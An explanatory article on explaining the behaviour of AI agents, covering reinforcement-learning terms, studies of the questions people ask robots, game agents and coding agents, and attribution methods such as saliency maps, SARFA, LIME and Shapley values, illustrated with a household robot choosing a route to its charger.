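# Explaining agent behaviour: what users ask and what explanation methods supply

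## Agents, policies and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make what AI systems do understandable to people. Most of its methods were developed for programs that give one answer to one input, such as a label for a photograph or a decision on a loan application. A smaller branch deals with agents, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program, or a language model that rebooks flights through an airline's software. An agent acts repeatedly in an environment, and each action changes what it faces next. Methods for explaining why an agent did something borrow heavily from the older work on single answers. They also draw on reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward, which supplies most of the vocabulary.

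### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and receives a numerical reward, but nobody shows it the right action. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish this kind of learning by two features, which are trial and error and rewards that may come much later than the actions that earned them. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard formal setting and includes the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

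At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its current situation. For the can collector, this is only the battery level, high or low. The agent then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. One step later the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, along with a new state. The reward is +1 for each can, and −3 if the battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue the robot.

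Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside its body, and so does the calculation of the reward. The designers choose that calculation, and the agent learns to do whatever is rewarded. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

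A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. It is denoted π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A policy can be a small table, a handwritten program, or a neural network with millions of weights. Much of the demand for explanation methods arises because nobody can simply read the rule off the weights of a large network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. An observation is whatever the agent receives from the environment, and it is the same as the state if the agent sees everything relevant.

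The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later reward usually counting for less. The total from step t onwards is

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 10, and the same reward two steps later counts as 8.1. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

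q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) = E<sub>π</sub>[G<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub> = s, A<sub>t</sub> = a]

The E stands for an average over everything that chance might do.

Some invented numbers for the can collector show how this differs from immediate reward. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in half a can. A search has an even chance of running a high battery down to low, or a low one down to nothing, and γ is 0.9. With a low battery, recharging earns 0 on the next step and waiting earns 0.5. Yet under the best policy recharging has a Q-value of about 12.4, against 11.7 for waiting and 11.3 for searching, because it leads to a state in which the robot can search without risk. Someone who looked only at the next reward would not understand why the robot recharges.

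Many agents never compute a Q-value. Some training methods adjust the policy directly, and a policy can also be written by hand without Q-values. Q-values are still defined for these agents, and one could estimate them by running the agent many times and averaging the results, but no component of the agent has to store them.

### A robot with two routes

A second invented case is closer to what people ask about. A household robot has to get back to its charger, where it parks between jobs. A short route runs past the top of the stairs and a long route avoids them. The floor is wet and the battery is full. The robot's Q-values for the two routes split into a part for arriving, a part for energy and a part for falling (the name for such a split is *reward decomposition*):

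| Route | Arriving | Energy | Falling | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, past the stairs | +8 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Long | +7 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

Arriving is worth one point less on the long route because the robot gets there later. The −4 is an average that no actual trip would match. A one-in-ten chance of a fall with a penalty of 40 would produce it. The robot takes the long route because that route scores 5 and the one past the stairs scores 3. If the falling part had been milder than −2, the robot would have gone past the stairs. Its owner sees it take the long route and asks why.

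Sutton and Barto's textbook has an earlier example of this choice. In their section on *Q-learning*, they put an agent on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. They compare two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both of which pick a random move a tenth of the time to keep exploring. Q-learning estimates values as if only the best moves will follow, so it learns the short path along the edge. Sarsa accounts for the random moves still to come, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. During training, the Q-learning agent occasionally falls off and collects less reward than the Sarsa agent.

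The grid, the rewards and the rate of random moves are the same for both agents, so the environment only partly explains why the Sarsa agent keeps its distance. The agent sometimes moves at random, and its values take those moves into account. This is why the definition of a Q-value includes "follows its policy afterwards": an action's value depends on how the agent will behave later.

### One prediction and a whole run

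Unlike an agent's actions, a classifier's labels do not affect its later inputs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, uses the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The program labels a picture "spider" because it counts eight legs. If it had wrongly answered "beetle", the mistake might have mattered a great deal to an entomologist, but the next picture would have been the same.

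*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a classifier as y = f(x), where an explanation relates one input to one output. It represents an agent's run as a trajectory, τ = (s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>), where s is a state, a an action and o an observation. Success and failure are properties of the whole sequence, so a run can fail even if every step looks sensible.

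A single step in the sequence can still be treated as a classification, with the state as input and the action as output. Methods built for classifiers transfer to agents this way, often with little change. But this treatment leaves out reasons that lie in the agent's past, its future and its priorities. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) illustrates this with a small grid world, in which an agent must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one brings a large penalty with a small probability. Suppose someone asks why the agent moved right. It may have done so because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is further along in that direction, or because it puts speed above safety and the quick route crosses the ice. All three reasons can be true at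 once.

In a Markov decision process, the state must include everything about earlier events that affects what comes next. "Carrying the blue key" is therefore a feature of the present state, and a complete account of the inputs seems to omit nothing that the policy used to select the action. But that account does not explain how the agent came to be carrying the key, or where the move was supposed to lead.

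This distinction is harder to draw for language-model agents. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a language model plus perception, memory, tools, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back in. The policy is a property of this whole system. They also warn that a small error early in a plan can spread to the tasks that depend on it. For example, an agent might misread a date at step 2 and cancel the wrong flight at step 9. Cancelling that flight would be reasonable given what its memory held by then, so an explanation of step 9 alone could be fully accurate and still miss the mistake. The place to look for the mistake is the *execution trace*, the log of the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and actions.

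### What is to be explained, and to whom

Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Producing one involves finding causes and selecting a few of them. Explaining is also a social process, in which one party transfers knowledge to another. An explanation of an agent therefore has a target, a question it answers, and a person who asked.

The *target* is the thing to be explained. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, insist on keeping it apart from the *source*, the information that does the explaining. The robot's turn away from the stairs is a target. The puddle, the −4 for falling and a tumble during training are all possible sources for it. Pooling three earlier surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, they arrive at five targets, which look like this when applied to the robot:

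| Target | A question the owner might ask | Works counted by Rachum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it turn away from the stairs just now? | 105 |
| One trajectory | Which moments of this trip made it so slow? | 11 |
| The whole policy | How does it choose routes in general? | 192 |
| The objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| The learning process | How did it come to avoid the stairs? | 17 |

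The low figure for trajectories stands out because the trajectory distinguishes an agent from a classifier. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences. Saulières suspects the influence of classifier research, which explains either a single decision or the whole model. The two tallies overlap, since Saulières's survey is one of the three that Rachum and colleagues pooled. The policy figures are also high partly because Saulières includes some work that aimed for better performance and happened to produce a more readable policy. Even with a large discount for that, few researchers seem to have set out to explain a single run.

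The same target can need different explanations depending on who asks. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish between developers who need to check a system before releasing it, experts who work alongside it, and lay users who have to decide whether to trust it. They say that most explanation methods for reinforcement learning serve developers and experts. Miller adds that a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes, since telling the owner who mopped the floor an hour ago that it is wet, for example, gives them no new information.

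Suppose the owner gets only a heat map drawn over the robot's camera image. This is a form of *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its influence on an output. The map highlights the wet floor, and it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what produced the behaviour, because the water did lower the value of the short route. But the owner wanted to know why the robot went the long way when a shorter one was open. The map does not show what the robot stood to lose at the stairs, or that the 4 points for falling outweighed the 2 points that the short route saves in time and energy. A robot that avoided water to protect its wheels could produce the same bright patch. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a man who asks why his barn caught fire and is told that it contained oxygen. This is true but explains nothing, because the barns that did not burn contained oxygen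 too. Miller calls a display of causes attribution. People can sometimes build an explanation from it, and it would be enough for an engineer who only wanted to check that the camera picks up puddles, but it does not answer the owner's question.

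## What people ask about an agent's actions

The owner of the household robot asked why it went the long way round, but could also have asked what it would do with a nearly empty battery, or how to make it take the short route. Several research groups have collected the questions that people ask robots, game-playing programs and other AI systems. How often people ask "why" varies between collections, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers collected the questions.

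### The question types of Lim and Dey

Much of the sorting goes back to the computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey. They studied context-aware applications, which are programs that act on what their sensors pick up. A phone that silences itself when its owner walks into a meeting would be one. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), they gave people scenarios involving such programs, collected what these people wanted to know, and sorted the results into types. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, list types for a program's inputs, its outputs, its certainty and the ways of controlling it, along with several for its logic. Five types matter most for agents:

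| Type | General form | The robot owner's version |
|---|---|---|
| What | What did the system do? | Which way did it go? |
| Why | Why did the system do X? | Why did it take the long route? |
| Why not | Why did the system not do Y? | Why didn't it go past the stairs? |
| What if | What would the system do if Z happened? | What would it do if the battery were nearly empty? |
| How to | How can I get the system to do Y? | How do I get it to take the short route? |

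The owner's "why" and "why not" questions are nearly the same because the house has only two routes, but they differ in a game with thousands of possible moves.

*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) found that "why" was the most common type of question, but only about 48 of 250 participants (19%) asked it.

Lim and Dey also tested whether the answers helped users. With Daniel Avrahami, in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), they showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, gave them different types of explanation, and tested how well they understood the system. People who got why-answers understood it better and trusted it more. Those who got why-not answers didn't understand it as well as the why-answer group, but still performed adequately.

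The system was a decision tree, a program that classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no tests. A why-answer for a decision tree lists the tests that led to the outcome. A why-not answer must also describe a path the case did not follow, and the reader has to compare the two. This probably accounts for some of the extra effort. Using a decision tree also favours why-answers, because a few conditions give the full reason for any output. The robot's reason for avoiding the stairs, by contrast, includes its prediction of what will happen after it turns, which a list of sensor readings would leave out.

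### StarCraft players and their commentators

*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) applied the scheme to StarCraft II, a game in which two players build bases, gather resources and fight in real time. The researchers recruited 20 students who knew the game but did not study computer science. Each pair of students watched a 16-minute replay while thinking aloud. The researchers told them that one of the players was an unfinished AI with some flaws. The students generally believed this, and one guessed that the player "must have been programmed to spam". Both players were human professionals, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough for the study.

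The pairs could pause and rewind, and could click on any unit or building. They had to write down the decisions that mattered most to the outcome, and they asked each other 202 questions while doing so.

Dodge and Penney's group at Oregon State University also applied the scheme to professional commentary. Commentators cannot hear their audience, so they have to guess what it would ask. The group sorted 1,024 explanations from 16 commentators in ten tournament games by the question each one answered.

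| Question | Students' questions (202) | Commentators' explanations (1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| What | 148 (73%) | 595 (58%) |
| What could happen | 16 (8%) | 376 (37%) |
| Why did | 14 (7%) | 27 (3%) |
| How to | 9 (4%) | 233 (23%) |
| How good or bad was that action | 8 (4%) | 112 (11%) |
| Why didn't | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |

An explanation could answer several questions, so the commentators' percentages add up to more than 100. Some of the labels are also broader than Lim and Dey's. "What could happen" covers plain predictions as well as hypothetical cases, and "how to" includes any rule or tip about good play.

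Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the students' 202 questions, so the percentages could mainly reflect those two pairs. Without them, the share of what-questions is still 73% (45 of 62). The figures for "why" are less reliable, because the same two pairs asked 16 of the 21 why and why-didn't questions, and five pairs asked none.

"What" questions also cover more than play-by-play. Penney and colleagues found 21 that asked for details of the current state, such as which units a player was producing. Another 15 were about the past ("When did he start building [a] robotics facility?"), and 12 were about what was happening overall, such as "What's going on over there?", asked about troops that may have been preparing to fight. Someone who asks that wants to know what the player is up to, which is close to asking for a purpose. The researchers counted "What was the point of that?" as a why-question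 and "What the hell was that?" as a what-question, though the two speakers may have wanted the same thing.

The students were also talking to each other. Neither partner had access to the supposed AI's reasons, but with a few clicks either could find out what it was building. People may well be less likely to ask a question that nobody in the room can answer.

As a check, Penney and colleagues looked at commentary on two games and found that what-questions were answered by 54% of it in one game and 48% in the other. They took this as a sign that their students were typical. But both games are also among the ten that Dodge and colleagues analysed, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The commentary is also about players everyone knew were human.

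Dodge and colleagues offer several explanations for the 27 why-answers, and they do not conclude that viewers have no use for reasons. One explanation is that the audience was probably expert, and experts have little to ask when they see the move they expected. Another is that commentators have little time to give reasons. To explain why a player built air defences, a commentator has to connect an earlier scouting report with a later attack while the game continues. The commentators interrupted themselves and each other to keep up, and in one game a pair missed the destruction of a base because they were watching a fight elsewhere.

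Commentary classed under other labels also contained reasons. One commentator said that with four enemy units across the map, a player needs more fighters and therefore gets fewer workers. The researchers classed this as "how to", but it also explains why this player was not making more workers. It was quicker than a full answer to a "why" question because it applied a general rule to the present without going back over the past.

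### Questions for a household robot

The largest collection comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 1,893 questions about robots in the home from 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote two questions about it and two more general ones, and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them. One of the researchers then sorted the questions into 12 categories without using any earlier scheme.

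| Category | Share | A question from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? |
| Assessment of the work | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Are there any foods that have expired? |
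| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How did you know | 6.4% | How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat? |
| Mental states | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
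| Technical details | 2.7% | Do you need to be charged? |

The borders between categories are not sharp. A second person who sorted a sample of 96 questions agreed with the first on 79% of them. The share of why-questions depends heavily on where the borders are drawn. Wachowiak and colleagues note that "how did you decide" may be a request for causes, which makes it nearly a why-question, or a request for the procedure. An answer to "How did you decide how much water to use on the plants?" might be that the robot measured the soil moisture and compared it with a target. If "how did you decide" and "how did you know" are counted with "why", the three make up 21.6% of the questions, slightly more than questions about the details of the task.

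In 28% of the why-questions, people name the alternative they had in mind (the *foil*), as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" In the rest, the robot has to guess the foil.

The format of the report changed what people asked. Questions about task details made up 36% of the total after a written report and 16% after a video, which makes sense because the video had already shown those details. The videos prompted more questions about abilities and mental states. Reading a written report is roughly like coming home to a finished job, while watching a video is closer to cooking alongside a robot.

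People with little experience of robots asked more about plain facts. Among those who rated their experience at 3 or below on a seven-point scale, 23.3% of questions were about details of the task and 9.8% were about the state of the surroundings, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% among the more experienced participants. The more experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot decides. This group had only 24 people, and only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, so its members were experienced only relative to the other participants.

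The importance ratings produce a different order. Questions about potential problems rate highest, averaging 4.01 out of 5, although they make up only 6.1% of the dataset. "How did you know" questions follow at about 3.95. "Why" questions (3.58) and questions about mental states (3.53) have the lowest averages.

This result is easy to overstate. No category scored below 3.5, and the gap of 0.43 between potential problems and "why" is smaller than the typical difference between a generous rater and a strict one (0.58), although the gap remains after the statistical analysis accounts for that difference. A bigger problem is that participants rated their own questions. Someone required to write four questions about a video of a robot folding shirts might include "Why did you start with the sleeves?" and then rate it as unimportant. The same person might rate a why-question very differently after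 the robot had ruined a shirt.

### Rarely asked or not wanted

None of these collections has many why-questions. It does not follow that people have little use for the answers.

Surprise seems to be the main reason people ask why an agent did or didn't do something. In the StarCraft study, about half of the students' why and why-didn't questions came after something unexpected happened or something expected didn't. One student noticed a large force sitting in a corner and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?" Two of the pairs who asked no why-questions kept remarking that the player was doing the standard things. Lim and Dey had also found that people wanted to know "why" more when a system behaved unexpectedly.

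If that is right, the number of why-questions in a study depends on how many surprising events the researchers show participants. Wachowiak and colleagues took their videos from public robot demonstrations by companies and laboratories, which seldom publish footage of failures. A few of the written reports mention a failure, such as a broken plate, but the 9.8% mainly reflects questions about robots that work as intended. The researchers say they would like to add videos of errors and of robots breaking social norms.

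The wording of the prompt also affects what people ask, though its effect is harder to predict. Wachowiak and colleagues asked for questions that would require the robot "to explain itself and its behavior", which should have encouraged why-questions. But they also asked what a robot "should be able to answer", which encourages people to list features. People doing that will think of safety and breakdowns, whereas people watching a particular robot do something odd will probably ask about that.

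*Questioning the AI* reports almost the opposite result. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 IBM designers, whose products included tools for clinical decisions and supply chains. The researchers first wrote cards with the kinds of question that existing explanation algorithms could answer. The designers listed their users' questions, then discussed the cards and, if time allowed, ranked them. Questions about why the system gave a particular answer, or did not give another, often ranked highest. The designers said these questions came up naturally after a surprising or abnormal result. What-if questions ranked low, and the designers mentioned only three.

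One designer explained that knowing why a shipment will be late helps a manager decide what to do. The manager can do nothing about the weather, but if the cause is something small, a quick call might fix it. Similarly, a participant in Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset asks why the robot put the tools where it did "so next time I can find them".

The ranking does not carry over directly to agents, because the designers were reporting other people's questions and most of their products give one answer to one input. A product that scores shipments has no physical accidents to ask about, such as a dropped plate, which may partly explain why what-if questions fared so much worse at IBM than in the household study. Liao and colleagues also suggest that few commercial products offered what-if answers at the time, so people may not have thought to ask for them.

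Liao and colleagues used the cards and the interviews to assemble the *XAI question bank*, a list of typical questions for designers to check their products against. They also assigned explanation methods to the types of question. Of the 170 user questions that came up, 124 fitted the cards and 22 were not really about the AI (one asked for a summary of an article). The other 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what experience other people have had with the system. The cards had left these out because the researchers had started from what algorithms could explain.

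For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts on software that plans routes for many robots or game characters at once, and sent a questionnaire to ten more. They identified 23 kinds of question, all beginning with "why". Many are about problems, such as why an area is congested, why two robots are in a deadlock, or why one of them waited so long. Others are about differences between algorithms, or why the same spot is congested every time.

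This unanimity is partly a result of the researchers' method. They asked the experts about the reasons for the software's behaviour and reworded other questions as why-questions, because they define an explanation as an answer to a why-question. For example, they changed "What should I change about the input to get behavior X" to "why did I not get behavior X?", with the required change as the answer. In Lim and Dey's scheme, the original is a how-to question. The study therefore shows which reasons experts want, but not how often they want reasons rather than something else.

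Several experts told Brandao and colleagues that trouble usually starts with one core event, such as a robot blocking a path, and spreads from there. An engineer who asks why robot 40 is standing still may therefore need to hear about something robot 7 did several minutes earlier. One interviewee was more sceptical about explanations for people who share a workspace with robots, and thought it more urgent to make the robots move in ways nobody needs to ask about.

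How often people ask a question, how highly they rate it, and how much the answer improves their understanding are three different measures, and they may not agree. People most often ask a household robot about details of the task, but they give the highest ratings to questions about potential problems. In Lim, Dey and Avrahami's experiment, why-answers improved understanding, which neither counts nor ratings could have shown. The counts matter most for deciding what a robot should record, because a robot that keeps no log cannot answer the most common questions. But a low count is poor evidence for leaving out an explanation, since a rarely asked question can still be important.

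### People who work with language-model agents

There is much less evidence about language-model agents, and it is more recent and comes mostly from people who build software. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, 47.7% wanted transparency about the agent's activity in general, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. These are mostly what-questions about the past, like the StarCraft students' "temporal" questions. The stakes are higher here because an agent with access to files and accounts can do damage that its user does not notice.

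*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with early builders of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The interviews fit the point about surprise. One builder said that developers usually start to think about transparency when things go wrong. One interviewee described the most basic thing to know as "what information did they fetch and why?", which combines a what-question and a why-question.

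Counting questions in the logs of real sessions is not straightforward, because a message phrased as a question may be a correction. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses 162 messages that a human sent to coding agents during a project to speed up low-level code. It classes 44 of them (27%) as questions and 58 as instructions, but 63 have the form of a question, including 12 of the 19 corrections. A user who writes "Why are you still using the old file?" may want the agent to stop using it rather than explain why. The human in this project used questions mostly to steer the agent. Every large improvement came after a question that directed the agent to look somewhere else or challenged a limit it had claimed. Correction was also common in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions with real users, where the most frequent type of user keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects what the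 agent produces.

This research mostly leaves out ordinary users. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) makes the same criticism of explanation methods, most of which serve developers who are debugging or monitoring a system. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people building prototype agents guessed that end users might want little more than the names of the actions, though the builders themselves wanted to know more about how the agent would approach a task. Wachowiak and colleagues asked a hundred members of the public what they would want to know about household robots, but nobody seems to have done the same for these agents.

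### Questions about inputs

Feature attribution deals only with inputs, and very few people ask about inputs explicitly. In the household dataset, the closest category is "how did you know", with 6.4% of the questions. It covers the sources of the robot's knowledge, which may be its sensors, its training or something it was told. A heat map over the camera image could begin to answer "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" by showing whether the robot looks at the stains. But only 28 questions in this category are about the properties of objects. More are about how the robot knew what the goal required or when it had reached it, and a map of one image is less help with those.

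Other categories of question seem to concern inputs but don't ask which part of the present situation led to the agent's output. Someone who asks "Are there any foods that have expired?" wants to know about the food in the fridge, whether or not the expiry dates influenced anything the robot did. The "input" questions in the XAI question bank are about the data a system learned from, such as how large the sample was or what biases it might have.

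Identifying an input can still answer a question that does not mention inputs. If the robot put the eggs in the fridge because it read "keep refrigerated" on the box, a method that identifies the label tells the person what they need to know. Such a method works less well for "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", because the date on the carton may explain why the robot threw the milk away but not why it didn't ask.

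## What saliency maps and feature weights say about an action

A feature attribution takes one number that the agent computes in one state, such as an action's probability or Q-value, and divides the credit for it among the inputs. These inputs may be pixels, sensor readings or, for a language-model agent, steps of an execution trace. Several methods can divide the credit, and they can identify different inputs as important.

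### Blurring part of the screen

The most direct way is to hide something and see what changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with neural networks that play old Atari video games from the screen image. Each network has two outputs: a score for every action, which determines the policy, and an estimate of future reward. The researchers make a saliency map of one frame like this:

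1. They pick a point on the screen and blur a small area around it. If the ball in a game of Pong is there, its position becomes uncertain.
2. They feed the blurred frame to the network and leave all earlier frames as they were.
3. They compare the new action scores with the original ones. The saliency of the point is S = ½‖π<sub>u</sub>(I) − π<sub>u</sub>(I′)‖², where π<sub>u</sub> is the list of action scores, I the original sequence of frames and I′ the sequence with the blur.
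4. They repeat this for points five pixels apart and colour the screen by the results.

A second map, in another colour, does the same for the estimate of future reward. The researchers chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the map of a typical frame before the shot, the scores depended on little besides the agent's own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked because this opponent was predictable. The map supports the claim that the agent relied mainly on its own paddle, but the fixed routine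 and the reason it worked are inferences, though reasonable ones.

Squaring the difference removes its direction, so a ball that is bright on the map may have made the chosen action either more or less likely. The formula also adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions, including ones the agent was never going to take.

### Effects on other actions

*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a method for tying a saliency map to a single action. Gajcin and Dusparic describe its use on a chess program, where it removes a piece from the board and compares the expected reward of the move before and after. The piece gets a high score only if removing it strongly affects this move and has little effect on the others.

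In the household robot example, this filters out two kinds of change. Suppose that hiding the charger from the robot's camera lowers the Q-values of both routes by 6 points. The long route's Q-value changes a lot, but the robot still prefers that route by the same margin, so the sight of the charger does not account for the choice. Or suppose there is a third route, through the garden, with a very low Q-value that rises slightly when a flowerpot is hidden. A map that adds up changes over all actions would highlight the flowerpot, although the robot would not have taken that route either way.

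SARFA scores each feature on specificity and relevance, then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5 but have a harmonic mean of 0.18. Each saliency map is computed for one action, so the same position can have several maps. The paper shows separate maps for the top three moves in a chess position.

### Reading off the weights

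Some models need no experiments because they are weighted sums. With a full battery, the long route's lead over the short one can be written as

lead = −2 + 4 × wet

where "wet" is 1 for a wet floor and 0 for a dry one. On a dry floor there is no risk of slipping, so the short route is worth 7 and the robot takes it. On a wet floor the long route leads by 2. The weight of 4 is the attribution.

A weighted sum can approximate a neural network's behaviour near a particular input. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each and finds the weights that fit best. The resulting model is called a local surrogate, and its weights hold only near that input. Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers have used LIME on agents, but that methods relying on a training set may need adjusting, because an agent learns from its own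 experience and has no fixed training set. They also describe a surrogate that approximates the agent's Q-values across all states, using a decision tree with a small linear model at the end of each branch.

The choice of which output to explain matters as much as the choice of method. If the robot's owner asked for the weights behind the long route's Q-value, the wet floor would get a weight of zero, because that Q-value is 5 whether the floor is wet or dry. The water affects the decision only by making the other route worse.

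### Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time can miss features that matter when any one of them is enough to produce the action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that reads road signs. The sign at the first junction shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and one version of the car turns right if it sees either. The car still turns right if only the arrow or only the distance is covered, so each feature looks irrelevant when tested alone.

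The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together, gets round this. It lets the features become known one after another, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>C ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the set of all features, C is a set of features that does not include feature i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to C. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i. In the car example, the arrow and the distance each get 0.25, which add up to the rise from 0.5 (a random turn) to 1.

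For the robot, take two features, the floor and the battery, and suppose that it made 24 trips to its charger:

| Floor | Battery | Trips | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Full | 12 | Long |
| Wet | Low | 3 | Short |
| Dry | Full | 8 | Short |
| Dry | Low | 1 | Short |

Beechey and colleagues fill in missing information by averaging the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match what is known. With neither feature known, this gives the long route a chance of 12 in 24, or 0.5. If only the wet floor is known, the chance is 12 in 15, or 0.8. If only the full battery is known, it is 12 in 20, or 0.6. With both known, it is 1.0.

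| Order | Wet floor adds | Full battery adds |
|---|---|---|
| Floor first | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Battery first | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | **0.35** | **0.15** |

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between knowing none of the features and knowing all of them. For the short route, the values are −0.35 and −0.15.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among features that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, features that always contribute equally must get equal shares, a feature that never contributes must get nothing, and the shares for a weighted mix of two policies must be the same mix of their separate shares. These conditions determine how to divide the credit once someone has chosen the value function v, and choosing v requires deciding what it means for a feature to be "unknown".

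Suppose the robot also detects whether there is a mop in the hall. The mop is there exactly when the floor is wet, and the policy ignores it. Under the averaging method, knowing about the mop is as good as knowing about the water, so the mop, the water and the battery get one sixth each. The alternative method fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. It gives the mop zero, but it relies on what the robot would do with a mop on a dry floor, which never happens. Beechey and colleagues prefer the averaging method for this reason, and stress that readers need to know which method produced the values.

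Exact values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has 16 features and therefore 65,536 sets, which Beechey and colleagues described as the limit of what they could compute exactly. The Atari networks take in 6,400 pixels, so in practice researchers estimate the values from samples.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

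Beechey and colleagues also show that the question "what did this feature contribute?" is incomplete unless the asker specifies what the feature contributed to. The feature could contribute to the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), to the outcome (the reward the agent goes on to collect), or to a prediction of the outcome, which the agent or an observer might make.

At the car's first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The arrow contributes to the car's behaviour, because the car follows it, but not to the outcome. The distance of 10 miles lowers a prediction of the car's total reward, because it means the car still has a long way to go. It lowers the prediction even if the car ignores distances.

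In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Beechey and colleagues look at a position where the agent has to block a line or lose. When they explain the outcome, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. All nine squares get zero when they explain the prediction of the outcome, because the result is always a draw and no square helps to predict it.

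The contributions can also differ in sign. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the clue after the agent's first guess leaves two possible codes. This clue contributes positively to the behaviour and the outcome because it narrows down the next guess, but negatively to the prediction because a different clue would have left only one code.

The robot's wet floor behaves in the same way. If the short route is worth 3 on a wet floor and 7 on a dry one, whatever the battery level, the figures for the 24 trips are as follows:

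| Attributed number | Nothing known | Both known | Wet floor | Full battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: chance of the long route | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Outcome: reward if the robot acts on what it knows | 4.0 | 5.0 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Prediction: an observer's estimate of the reward | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.85 | +0.35 |

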